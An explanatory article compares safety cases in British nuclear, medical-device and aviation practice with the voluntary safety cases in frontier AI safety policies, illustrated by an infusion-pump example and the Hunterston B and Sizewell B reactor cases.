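# What nuclear, aviation and medical-device safety cases require that voluntary AI safety cases leave out

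## What a safety case is and how one is built

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The operators of British nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft write them, usually for a regulator who can refuse permission to operate. Some companies that build the most capable AI models have recently begun to write similar documents under rules they set themselves.

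*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a much-cited definition from a British defence standard. Under this definition, the argument has to show that the system is "acceptably safe for a specific application", and its author must also say where the system will run. "Acceptably" means that some risk will remain, and "specific" means that a case for one use does not carry over to another. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that the conclusion has to concern an outcome. It may help that a developer followed every standard and ran the best tests available, but someone still has to argue from those facts that the system is safe. Until someone does, the working assumption is that it is unsafe.

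### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that the author wants to show is true. Evidence consists of the facts the author relies on, such as test results, engineering analyses and service records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, which a pile of test reports lacks. In a large case, the author breaks the top claim into a hierarchy of smaller claims, until each claim at the bottom is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it directly.

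Engineers often draw this hierarchy as a diagram, because a long prose argument with many cross-references is hard to follow and even harder to challenge. The best-known notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, maintains the rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Claims are called "goals" in GSN and go in rectangles. A "strategy", in a parallelogram, describes the reasoning that leads from a goal to the goals beneath it. A "solution", in a circle, refers to an item of evidence. Other shapes hold the context in which a claim applies and the assumptions it depends on. Arrows join the shapes and may not form loops, so a claim cannot support itself.

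A plainer notation, claims-arguments-evidence, comes from the British consultancy Adelard and uses the three elements in its name. *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, guidance from Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD), describes a similar device, the claim tree, as a simplified version of GSN. The choice of notation matters less than it might seem. SCSC says that drawing an argument in GSN does nothing to establish that it is true, and only shows a critic where to challenge it.

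### A worked example: a hospital pump

A hypothetical pump feeds morphine into a patient's vein at a rate the nurse types in. Its maker wants to show that the pump will not overdose anyone.

The claim that the pump "will not overdose anyone" is too vague to argue for, so the maker first specifies the context: a particular model of pump and version of its software, used by trained nurses on adult surgical wards. The maker also defines "overdose", here as more morphine in an hour than the hospital's maximum for an adult.

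The next step is to identify the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. Suppose the maker's engineers find three hazards. A fault could drive the motor faster than the rate on the screen. A nurse could type 50 instead of 5 and the pump could accept it. Or gravity could drain the whole bag into the patient when someone opens the pump to change the line. The natural strategy is to show, one hazard at a time, that the design controls each. Every sub-claim then needs its own evidence. For the motor, the engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. They also break the flow sensor on purpose to see whether the pump stops.

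A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. SCSC distinguishes a rebuttal, which is a counter-claim supported by its own argument, from undercutting, in which the critic only presents facts that count against the case. In the pump example, the reviewer undercuts the case. The pump checks each rate against a file of limits, in millilitres per hour, for every solution the hospital stocks. Service records show that pumps on two wards still hold last year's file. The hospital has since switched to a stronger morphine solution, so those pumps would accept a dangerous rate.

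SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) lists four ways to deal with this kind of doubt: change the design, change how people operate the system, add an independent line of argument, or collect more evidence. The maker changes the design, because an order to update the files every month, though cheaper, would depend on the same staff who let them go out of date. New software compares the pump's file with the pharmacy's current one and will not start the pump if they differ.

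In GSN terms the finished case looks like this:

```
G1  Goal: The pump will not give an adult ward patient an overdose of morphine
    C1  Context: pump model, software version, adult surgical wards, trained nurses
    C2  Context: "overdose" = more than the hospital's hourly maximum for an adult
    S1  Strategy: argue over each credible hazard
        C3  Context: list of credible hazards
        A1  Assumption: the list is complete
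        G2  Goal: No single fault can drive the motor faster than the set rate
            Sn1  Solution: fault tree for motor and controller
            Sn2  Solution: results of tests with deliberately broken parts
        G3  Goal: The pump refuses any rate above the limit for the drug
            Sn3  Solution: test record for the limit check
            D1   Defeater, challenges G3: service records showing old limits
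                 on two wards
                 CG1  Goal, challenges D1: No pump in service can start with
                      an old limits file
                      Sn4  Solution: test record for the start-up check
                      Sn5  Solution: log of new software on every pump
        G4  Goal: Morphine cannot drain in by gravity when a nurse opens the pump
            Sn6  Solution: bench tests of the automatic clamp
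```

The answer to the defeater is itself a claim and needs its own evidence. Without Sn5, the log of installations, the maker would have shown only that the new software works, and the two wards might still be running the old version. If the maker had found no answer, G3 would have been defeated, and someone would have had to judge whether the claims above it still held. GSN has no rule for making that judgment. SCSC leaves it to experts, who may decide that the remaining support is enough for the claim above. They could hardly decide that here, because nothing else in the tree deals with typing errors.

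Some risk remains even if every claim in the safety case is true. A frail patient can be harmed by a dose below the adult maximum, and two faults at once might defeat the motor's protection. Someone has to assess and accept this "residual risk". According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), established safety practice gives that job to a "risk owner", who either accepts the risk or spends more to reduce it.

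A1 is probably the weakest line in the tree. An assumption in GSN is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support. Suppose the pharmacy fills a bag at ten times the strength on its label. The patient gets an overdose because nobody put that hazard on the list, even though the motor, the limit check and the clamp all work and every test record is accurate.

### Low risk and high confidence

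The claim "this pump will almost never fail" is about risk. Confidence is how sure one is that the claim is true. A safety case can be strong on one and weak on the other, and a common mistake is to give a very low risk figure with little evidence to support it.

In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) worked out how to combine a claimed failure probability with the confidence in that claim. In the pump example, the engineers are 99% confident that the limit check fails at most once in 2,000 uses, a probability of 0.0005. A cautious hospital can use both numbers to calculate the failure probability it should plan for.

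It depends on where the other 1% of belief lies, and the engineers have not said. In the worst case the check fails every time if the claim is false, and fails exactly once in 2,000 uses if the claim is true. The probability that it fails on the next use is then

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495,

or about 1 in 95. That is some twenty times worse than the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt. In general, with a claimed bound *y* and a doubt *x*, the worst case is *x* + *y* − *xy*. A better pump would barely help: cut *y* to zero and the answer is still 1 in 100. The engineers need to reduce *x*.

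Testing quickly lowers the worst-case probability of failure. One successful use rules out a check that always fails, and a run of successes makes other high failure rates unlikely. Bishop and colleagues calculate that after 50 uses without a failure, the worst case falls from 0.010495 to 0.000573, close to the original claim. On these assumptions it never falls below 0.0005, however long the run, because the engineers did not specify how their belief was spread below that figure. The result also holds only if the test uses resemble real ones and the testers notice every failure, and both conditions are hard to meet.

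The same arithmetic applies to professional safety assessors. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) asked 12 experts to judge a safety function from a nuclear case study. Three were very doubtful. The others were about 90% confident that it would fail on fewer than 1 in 100 demands. But they also saw a small chance that it was much less reliable, which raised the average failure probability implied by their full range of beliefs to about 1 in 100.

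Doubts also add up across a tree. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated confidence in the top claim of a fragment of an AI safety case by summing the doubts about its parts. With this method, 95% confidence in the top claim requires at least 95% confidence in every part, and if one part is at exactly 95%, all the others must be certain. They call that practically impossible for their fragment, which is only a piece of a much larger case. Summing is pessimistic, since separate lines of evidence can make up for each other's gaps, but doubts about the parts still tend to lower confidence in the top claim.

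SCSC therefore advises authors to keep the risk argument separate from the confidence argument. In its example of an insulin pump, the risk argument covers the hazards to the patient. The confidence argument covers questions such as whether the design document describes the pump the patient is wearing, since patients might tamper with theirs, and whether the inexperienced engineer who wrote the document made mistakes. An author could collect this kind of reassurance forever, so they have to say where to stop and defend that choice.

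### Goal-setting and prescriptive regulation

A prescriptive regulator specifies what to build, such as how thick a vessel must be or which valve it needs, and inspectors check that the operator has complied. A goal-setting regulator states what the operator must achieve and lets it choose how. The operator must then make a safety case, which is an argument that its chosen methods are good enough.

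British industries have tended to adopt safety cases after disasters, starting with nuclear power. A reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire in 1957, and according to Habli and colleagues the industry adopted safety cases in response in 1965. Under the Nuclear Installations Act of the same year, sites hold licences that require them to have a safety case. The offshore industry followed with safety case regulations in 1992, after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea. Railways adopted safety cases after a fire at King's Cross station and a derailment at Clapham, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

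The argument for goal-setting is that the people who design and run a plant understand it better than an official does, and that fixed rules go out of date when technology changes quickly. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)*, written for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes most licence conditions as goal-setting, which leaves the operator, who is responsible for safety, to work out the specifics. *UK Nuclear Safety Cases* (Brookes-Mann, 2017), an engineer's case for a nuclear industry code of practice, acknowledges that detailed codes work well where many plants do much the same job with much the same hazards.

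He complains that goal-setting puts newcomers at a disadvantage. An established operator can copy from years of approved safety cases, while a new one has only the regulator's principles and no guarantee that its interpretation is acceptable until it submits the finished case. He compares this to taking a driving test after reading only the Highway Code. Meeting a numerical target does not guarantee acceptance either. When ONR assessed the EPR, a reactor design proposed for Britain, the calculated risk of failure in its control systems met the relevant criteria. ONR still objected because the systems were complex and too alike, and similar backups can fail together.

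Freedom to choose the means has also produced a lot of paperwork. In June 2026 ONR merged two guides for its inspectors into one, *Safety cases*. The announcement, *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), presents the merger as part of an effort to return safety cases to their original purpose as practical, operational documents. Sixty years after safety cases began, the regulator with the longest experience of them therefore thinks that some have drifted from that purpose.

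It is hard to say whether safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues, who advocate the method, acknowledge that industries have adopted it because it looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider it effective, which is some evidence, but practitioners are not neutral judges of their own work.

### "As low as reasonably practicable"

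British law sets the required level of safety through a duty rather than a fixed number. Under the main statute, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must reduce risks to workers and others "so far as is reasonably practicable", according to the Health and Safety Executive's (HSE) *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. Specialists usually say "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and the HSE treats the two phrases as interchangeable outside formal legal documents.

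The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. The owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only after showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

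This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a second clamp on the hospital's pumps would cost £40,000 and prevent harm worth £30,000. The clamp would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the owner would have to fit it, since a cost one-third higher than the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. The judges ruled that the owner has to make the case, but they gave no ratio at which disproportion becomes gross, so owners and regulators still argue about it.

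The duty applies to the risk itself. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a second duty, under which an operator should also be "as confident as reasonably practicable" that the claimed risk is correct. Two of them had worked on a study of computers in the nuclear industry that recommended it. In 2011 Bishop and colleagues reported that nobody had adopted this second duty.

### Where airliners fit

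Buhl and colleagues list aviation among the industries that use safety cases, and other writers on AI do the same. For civil airliners this is true only in a loose sense. A manufacturer that wants a new airliner certified works through a set of prescribed safety assessments, some with numerical targets, and the result seldom carries the name "safety case". When SCSC surveyed guidance on such cases by industry, its entry for civil aviation covered an air traffic service and nothing on certifying aircraft. (Military aircraft are different: Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British ones had a safety case drawn in GSN.)

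The airliner assessments still involve much of the same work. Engineers identify what could fail, rate how bad each failure would be, and produce evidence that the worst ones are rare enough. The main difference is that a nuclear operator has to explain why its evidence shows that the plant is safe, whereas an airliner manufacturer mostly shows that it met the requirements, and the people who wrote those requirements have to justify them. SCSC holds that conforming to a standard is never enough by itself to make a compelling argument. That warning matters most when a design does something the standard's writers did not foresee.

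### Frontier safety policies

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability, and a frontier safety policy is a company's published rules for judging and limiting severe risks from such models. Typically the company names some dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and promises extra safeguards for any model that crosses one. The policy covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers a single system in a single setting. Buhl and colleagues explain why a company might include safety cases in its policy. Nobody knows which safeguards models will need in two years, so a company that commits to a detailed list today may commit to the wrong one. It can instead promise to use a safety case to show, when the time comes, that its safeguards are sufficient. Writing a safety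 case also makes the company state assumptions that a policy tends to leave unstated, above all that a model below the thresholds is safe. Safety cases also appealed because of their record in dangerous industries. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their policies, although some assurance engineers dispute how much of the original method the AI versions keep.

### Five questions for any safety case

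We can ask the same questions about the safety case for a reactor, a pump or a language model. What does the author claim, and for which use? What evidence did people accept as enough? Who reviewed the argument, did the reviewers answer to the people who wrote it, and could they stop the system from operating? Did the author state confidence as a number, in words, or not at all? When a claim turned out to be false, what happened to the system and to the people who had vouched for it?

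## Hunterston B: a nuclear safety case revised after its limit was passed

Hunterston B is a nuclear power station on the west coast of Scotland with two reactors, Reactor 3 and Reactor 4. In March 2018 its operator, EDF, shut down Reactor 3 for an inspection and found more cracking in the graphite core than the safety case allowed. EDF kept the reactor shut for more than two years while it wrote a new case that allowed more cracks. This could mean that the safety case worked, or that EDF raised a limit because it was inconvenient.

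### What a British site licence requires

Running a reactor in Britain requires a licence from ONR, which attaches numbered conditions to it. ONR's *LC 14*, a guide for its inspectors, lists the conditions that concern safety cases. Condition 14 requires the operator to have arrangements for writing and assessing safety cases at every stage from design to decommissioning. Condition 15 requires periodic review, which in practice means at least every ten years. Conditions 19, 20, 21 and 35 require documents that justify construction, design changes during construction, commissioning and decommissioning.

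Two other conditions matter most for Hunterston. Condition 23 requires the operator to have an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to derive its operating limits from that case. An operating limit is a measurable bound beyond which operation is no longer justified. Condition 22 covers modifications to an existing plant. EDF made its requests under this condition, although it proposed no physical change to the reactors, only a new justification for running them with cracked bricks.

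The operator must review a case internally before it reaches ONR. It first sorts its safety documents by the harm that errors in the work could cause. It may not sort them by its own estimate of the risk, so it cannot avoid scrutiny by calculating a low risk. For the higher categories, people who neither wrote the case nor run the plant carry out an "independent nuclear safety assessment". The case then goes to a nuclear safety committee for advice. EDF's *Safety regulator gives permission for the restart of Hunterston B reactor* (2019) describes its committee as a body of independent industry experts. The internal assessors still work for the company that wants to run the reactor. ONR is the only reviewer with no tie to EDF, and it can also withhold permission.

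ONR's specialists judge the case against the *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. The latest version (2026) is a consultation edition, and most of the principles are guidance rather than law. Under SC.7, the operator should identify where it is uncertain and make its assumptions pessimistic enough to compensate. Under another principle, operators should tell the reader when artificial intelligence has substantially influenced a safety case.

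The principles also contain numerical risk levels, of which these are the most important for accidents:

| Measure, per year | Basic safety level | Regulatory focus level |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that an accident's radiation kills a given person, on or off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Frequency of accidents at one facility that could give someone off the site more than 1,000 millisieverts | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
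| Risk of an accident at the site that kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

ONR treats a risk above the basic safety level as unacceptable, but an old plant may still run above it for a time if the operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term. Inspectors stop looking for improvements when a credible estimate puts the risk below the regulatory focus level. Between the two levels, they look at whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The levels have no legal force, and inspectors compare them with best estimates of the risk where they can. At Hunterston, however, the argument was mostly about how many bricks could crack before the control rods might stick.

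### Why the bricks crack

Each reactor core contains about 3,000 graphite bricks, 825 millimetres tall and 460 across. Keys hold neighbouring bricks together by fitting into slots called keyways. The graphite slows neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going. The columns of bricks form the channels for the fuel, control rods and cooling gas.

Years of radiation shrink the graphite. Stress builds up at the keyways on the outside of a brick until a crack starts there and runs the brick's full height. Engineers call this keyway root cracking and had long expected it late in a reactor's life. The bricks cannot be replaced. A brick with a single crack that has opened by less than 6 millimetres behaves much like an intact one. Wider cracks, and bricks split into two or more pieces, allow the core to distort.

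ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020) sets out what the core must do despite the cracks. The control rods and fuel must be able to move freely, the gas must cool the fuel, and the graphite must still slow neutrons and absorb heat. EDF had to show this for normal operation, for faults, and for an earthquake of a severity expected only once in 10,000 years.

The control rods were the main concern because they shut the reactor down. Each reactor has 81 rods, and twelve are jointed so that they can enter a more distorted channel. Those twelve can shut the reactor down alone, and a nitrogen system can then keep it shut down. EDF treated the jointed rods and the nitrogen system as an extra layer of protection, and based its case on every rod entering its channel.

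### What the inspection found in 2018

EDF first saw a keyway root crack in August 2014, in one of a few Reactor 4 bricks known to shrink unusually fast. It found the first one in an ordinary brick in Reactor 3 in October 2015. By 2018 the safety case included a "currently established damage tolerance level" of 700 cracked bricks. EDF had analysed a core with that much damage and concluded that it would still work. The safety case also included a lower "operational allowance" of 350, which EDF intended to stay below to keep a margin.

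The third element was a limit on how long the reactor could run between inspections. ONR's *Fault Studies Assessment of Hunterston B Power Station Reactor 3 Graphite Core* (2020) explains that EDF inspected the core, forecast how quickly more bricks would crack, and calculated how long the reactor could run before the forecast reached the allowance. EDF then had to shut the reactor down and inspect the core again.

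Before the March 2018 inspection, EDF told ONR that Reactor 3 would restart as planned if the results were as expected, and might run for a shorter period if they were somewhat worse. If EDF found more than 13 newly cracked bricks, it would need a new safety case. EDF inspected 28 fuel channels and found 25 newly cracked bricks. Fourteen had cracked at the keyway, as expected. The other 11 had cracked because a neighbouring brick had cracked, and EDF's forecasts had left out this "induced" cracking.

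EDF inspected a sample of bricks and used a statistical model called CrackSim to estimate how many of the rest were cracked, rather than counting 350 cracked bricks directly. ONR's *Return to service safety case for Reactor 4 following core inspection results* (2019) gives the figure for Reactor 3 as 505 cracked bricks at 99.9% confidence, meaning that, according to the model, there was only a 1 in 1,000 chance of more. Reactor 3 was therefore well above its allowance but well below the tolerance level.

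That summer EDF inspected another 38 channels close to known cracks, and found 70 cracked bricks in 26 of them. It also reinspected 17 channels from March to check whether bricks were cracking while the reactor was off, and found that a few had changed. Some bricks had partial cracks that might grow and split them into three or more pieces. EDF had considered this possibility eight years earlier, but its safety case did not explicitly justify running the reactor with such bricks. Some cracking had also produced small bits of loose graphite, which might block the flow of gas to the fuel.

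### New limits for Reactor 4

EDF sought permission for Reactor 4 first, because it was less worn. An inspection in October 2018 covered about a tenth of its core and found 36 cracked bricks, from which CrackSim estimated 319 at 99.9% confidence. That was within the allowance of 350, but the reactor would soon have passed it. EDF proposed new limits:

| Cracked bricks | Allowance: old | Allowance: 2019 | Tolerance level: old | Tolerance level: 2019 |
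|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 350 | 700 | 700 | 1,331 |
| One crack, open more than 12 mm | 100 | 100 | none set | 200 |
| Two or more cracks | 180 | 200 | 350 | 400 |

The totals roughly doubled, but the allowances for the damage that distorts the core barely changed. The old limits in the last row covered only bricks with exactly two cracks. EDF also dropped a separate limit of 20 bricks with cracks open more than 18 millimetres. The figure of 1,331 represents a core in which every fuel brick in the central part of five layers has cracked, along with a fifth of those in the layer above or below.

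Inspections gave the first support for these numbers. After the surprise in Reactor 3, EDF added induced cracking to CrackSim. The revised model predicted 24 cracked bricks in a representative sample of Reactor 4's channels, and EDF found 18. EDF also used computer models of the whole core. In its calculations for cores with singly and doubly cracked bricks, the control rod channels could distort 2.8 times as much in normal operation, and 2.69 times as much in the earthquake, before the rods might stick. EDF ran separate calculations with 200 bricks in several pieces and again reported large margins.

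Part of the improvement came from a change in how EDF modelled the reactor's response to an earthquake. The old model had joined the top of the reactor's concrete vessel to the surrounding building, which exaggerated the vessel's shaking. When EDF removed that connection, the predicted shaking of the core fell sharply. An ONR civil engineering inspector accepted the new model but told the graphite inspector to consider a more severe version as well, who did so.

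Besides EDF's calculations, ONR drew on advice from statisticians at the Health and Safety Laboratory, researchers at the universities of Manchester and Birmingham, and an independent committee on graphite. The statisticians found no good evidence that the two reactors were cracking at different rates. Their own forecast of how wide the cracks would open was slightly worse than EDF's. Both forecasts were based on little data, since EDF had measured only about ten cracks more than once.

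Physical testing was the weakest part of the evidence. EDF had not yet used a test rig to validate its treatment of bricks broken into several pieces, and argued that waiting for such work would be "grossly disproportionate" to the added risk. This is the test from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, with months of lost electricity sales counted as a cost. EDF used a similar argument against installing nitrogen systems like those at two newer stations, Heysham 2 and Torness, which can shut a reactor down as well as keep it shut down, saying this would require extremely invasive changes to the core and the pressure vessel. EDF also promised to watch for distortion during operation by timing the rods as they fell and measuring the load on the grab that lifts the fuel. It admitted that the load measurements would add little because it expected to refuel only once in the period.

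The graphite inspector did not object to four more months of operation, but described a shortfall in the evidence for the new allowances. The inspector also wrote that some of EDF's earlier forecasts were "not wholly accurate" when EDF had no data from a more worn reactor to guide them.

### Permission measured in burn-up

ONR limited each permission by core burn-up, the total energy a reactor has produced since it first generated electricity. Burn-up is measured in terawatt-days, and a year at 80% power adds slightly less than half of one. It is a better measure than calendar time because graphite ages mainly while the reactor is running.

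| Permission | Reactor | Burn-up limit (terawatt-days) | Approximate running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 4 | 16.025 | 4 months |
| August 2020 | 3 | 16.425 | 6 months |
| September 2020 | 4 | 16.25 | 6 months |
| April 2021 | 3 | 16.7 | 6 months |
| April 2021 | 4 | 16.52 | 6 months |

The 2019 limit was based on a comparison with Reactor 3, which had stopped at about 16.2 terawatt-days and whose core EDF had already inspected thoroughly. Reactor 4 would finish its four months with a younger core than that. But ONR (2019) said that Reactor 4's longer-term condition "remains uncertain" and that EDF would have to justify any further operation.

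Reactor 3 already had the most cracking of the four reactors at Hunterston and its sister station, Hinkley Point B, so any further running would take it into conditions that nobody had inspected. Its safety case was also harder to make because EDF had found two mistakes in its earthquake analysis. The core model had not properly included the building's rocking motion, and the keys at the ends of the bricks might be up to 45% weaker than EDF had assumed.

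With both corrections, the earthquake itself could crack bricks, so ONR pressed EDF for a fuller analysis. EDF forecast that Reactor 3 would have 49 bricks with two or more cracks after six months, and calculated that the earthquake might add up to 100. The total of about 150 was half the 300 that the new case tolerated. ONR's graphite specialists had given the original submission an amber rating because they needed so much extra evidence, but they accepted the case once EDF supplied it. The project inspector also checked that EDF had completed its own independent assessment and taken the case to its nuclear safety committee.

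In September 2020 ONR (2020) allowed Reactor 4 to run for about six more months. The final permissions followed on 13 April 2021, according to Nuclear Engineering International. By then EDF had announced that the station would stop generating and begin to remove its fuel by 7 January 2022. ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7799* (2021) required one more satisfactory inspection before each reactor could restart. Reactor 3's last limit, 16.7 terawatt-days, was the same burn-up ceiling as in the safety case it breached in 2018, but EDF now had to justify the final period of operation in two stages, with an inspection between them.

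### Did EDF raise the limit to fit the cracks?

The order of events looks bad for EDF. After Reactor 3 passed 350 cracked bricks, EDF proposed an allowance of 700 for Reactor 4. A year later EDF forecast that Reactor 3 could reach 781 by the end of its next run, which would have exceeded the 700 limit too, and the new case for Reactor 3 had no operational allowance. The tolerance level rose from 700 to 1,331 and then, under a new name, to 1,900. EDF had even drafted increases to the allowance before the March 2018 inspection, though ONR had not approved them. The same objection applies to AI companies, which have also changed the thresholds in their own safety policies.

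ONR answered that the old allowance was "arbitrary". EDF had chosen it as a convenient point to stop and inspect, and nothing in the core changed at the 350th crack. On this view, the safety argument depends on the gap between the forecast and the tolerance level, which remained large, and the six-month limit replaced the allowance as the trigger for an inspection. The make-up of the total also matters, because EDF's high-confidence forecasts for the more serious kinds of damage in Reactor 3 totalled only 180 bricks. The rest of the 781 would have narrow cracks that barely affect the core's shape.

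EDF raised the crack allowance because the cracks were approaching it, but it had to show that the control rods would still enter the core, and its reactors stayed shut down until ONR agreed. Revisions to account for weaker keys, rocking motion and induced cracking made the safety argument harder for EDF to make. ONR's 2026 guide on safety cases lists the "unjustified erosion of conservatism" as a symptom of a poor case, but while some corrections to the earthquake model helped EDF's case, others hurt it.

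The tolerance level is more open to doubt. In 2020 ONR's graphite inspector noted that EDF had shown no margin beyond 1,331, so this figure appeared to be the most the core could tolerate under EDF's assumptions. EDF said those assumptions were pessimistic but had not calculated by how much. The inspector thought the method was "approaching its limit of viability" and recommended that any later case quantify the combined effect of the main pessimistic assumptions and uncertainties. Within eight months ONR had agreed to a new case with a limit of 1,900. ONR's account records that EDF supplied details of its pessimistic assumptions and that the inspector was content, but it gives no figure for their combined effect.

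The inspector had reasons to be satisfied. EDF had improved its model of bricks that crack into several pieces. The forecasts for April 2021, 947 cracked bricks in Reactor 3 and 929 in Reactor 4, were far below the new limit. The inspector found that the margin would be enough even if the core aged twice as fast as expected. EDF's analysis allowed for 200 bricks in three or more pieces, and EDF had not yet seen any. Another inspector found that parts of the earthquake assessment fell short of good practice, but accepted them based on qualitative judgement and further information from EDF.

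The 99.9% confidence figures cover only the uncertainty within CrackSim. The model did not include induced cracking, which caused the 2018 failure, so it could not have predicted that failure at any level of confidence. Uncertainty from outside the model also dominated the pump calculation earlier, and more modelling does little to reduce it. The short permissions probably did more, because they limited how far the core could age before EDF had to inspect it again.

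Those inspections could test the forecasts of cracking but not the claim about the earthquake, which rests almost entirely on calculation. A few years without a major earthquake also provide little evidence of how the core would have behaved in one expected once in 10,000 years.

### Repeated extensions under the current rules

The 2026 principles include one on "time at risk", which covers ageing plants whose safety margins have worn away. ONR says an operator may not rely solely on the risky period being short. A definite shutdown date can support the case, but inspectors should be wary of an operator that keeps extending the period because it has not finished the work needed to bring the risk back to normal. The principle doesn't fit Hunterston neatly because the graphite could not be repaired, though by 2021 EDF did have a closing date.

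ONR's guide on safety cases covers a similar situation, where an operator finds at a ten-yearly review that it cannot justify running until the next one. The operator then needs an adequate safety case for the time being, a plan to reach a safe shutdown, and a way to manage the uncertainty until then.

The duty to have a safety case continues after shutdown, because radioactive material remains on the site. In July 2025 ONR published its assessment of EDF's next case for the station, *Hunterston B Power Station Post Defuelling Safety Case*, which covers the period after EDF has removed the fuel.

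## Sizewell B: how much evidence reactor software needed

The designers of Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the east coast of England, made a computer the main means of detecting accidents and shutting the reactor down. Cracking changes a graphite core like Hunterston's gradually, but one wrong line of code can make a program fail on one input and work on every similar one. Testing alone therefore could not show that the software was safe enough. For that reason, Sizewell B's safety case is the closest of the established ones to a safety case for an AI model.

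*Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) describes the station's two protection systems. Both compare plant measurements, such as the coolant temperature, with set limits. Each has four channels and acts when two of them indicate a problem. It then drops the control rods and, if necessary, starts pumps and operates valves to limit the damage. The primary system runs on computers and covers every fault that the design has to allow for. The secondary system uses no computers, and a minister told Parliament that it would cover only "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989).

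### One failure in ten million demands

A protection system fails "on demand" if a fault occurs and the system does not act. Welbourne, in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, explains how low the probability of this has to be. He had worked for NNC, an engineering company that helped to review the Sizewell software. Regulators typically want a plant to release radioactive material less than once in a million years. Some faults, such as a loss of feedwater, can happen up to ten times a year. The probability that protection fails on any one of them can therefore be at most

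0.000001 ÷ 10 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million.

ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, gives the same requirement for Sizewell B and shows how the two systems met it together. The case claimed that the primary system would fail on 1 demand in 1,000 and the secondary on 1 in 10,000. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million. The simple backup was therefore claimed to be ten times more reliable than the software. A rare fault that the backup does not cover needs less protection. If such a fault occurs once in 1,000 years and the software fails on 1 demand in 1,000, the combination occurs once in a million years.

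The multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently. Two programs might not, because separate teams can misread the same requirement or make mistakes on the same difficult case. In *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge, Bloomfield and others, 1998), an official study group on computers in the nuclear industry concluded that extreme claims based on complete independence between programs "are not believable". The group recommended a very simple backup in some circumstances, since only a very simple design can plausibly be free of some kinds of design fault. The backup's simplicity matters more than whether it uses a computer, because a hardware system as complicated as the software would be about as hard to check.

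Other countries were more willing to rely on two computer-based systems. Welbourne reports that Canada's Darlington station had two computer-based shutdown systems, each with a claim of about 1 in 10,000, and that the French also treated two computer-based systems as independent. ONR still regards the independence of two complex computer systems as an open question. It normally expects a simple hardware backup wherever the requirement is stricter than 1 in 10,000, the best figure it accepts for any single computer-based safety system. The EPR's designers answered ONR's objections by claiming less reliability for their computers and adding a non-computerised system.

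### Production excellence and independent confidence building

In October 1991, a minister said that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, would not let the operator, Nuclear Electric, run the software without an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992) describes the "special case procedure" that the inspectorate used to assess software-based protection. When nobody can justify a component by the usual methods, the procedure requires the operator to build its case from several different kinds of evidence.

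ONR now groups this evidence under two headings. "Production excellence" means that the developers followed suitable standards, controlled quality and tested every function, and that people outside the design team checked the result. "Independent confidence building" means that a team independent of the suppliers examines the finished software, preferably by different methods. The operator arranges these checks, so the team may still report to the operator, as EDF's internal assessors did. For the most important systems, ONR also expects someone independent of the checkers to justify their choice of checks.

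Strong evidence under one heading can reduce the evidence ONR expects under the other, but cannot replace it. If the independent team finds many faults, they cast doubt on the whole production process, so the operator has to correct them, look for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks.

Welbourne lists the checks on the Sizewell B software, which served these purposes:

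| Check | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Review of documents and code | Mistakes visible to an expert reader |
| Tracing between requirements and code | Missing functions, or functions nobody had asked for |
| Analysis of the code without running it | Logical errors on paths that tests might miss |
| Comparison of the source code with the installed code | Errors introduced by translation into machine instructions |
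| Tests with random sequences of plant signals | Failures in simulated accidents |

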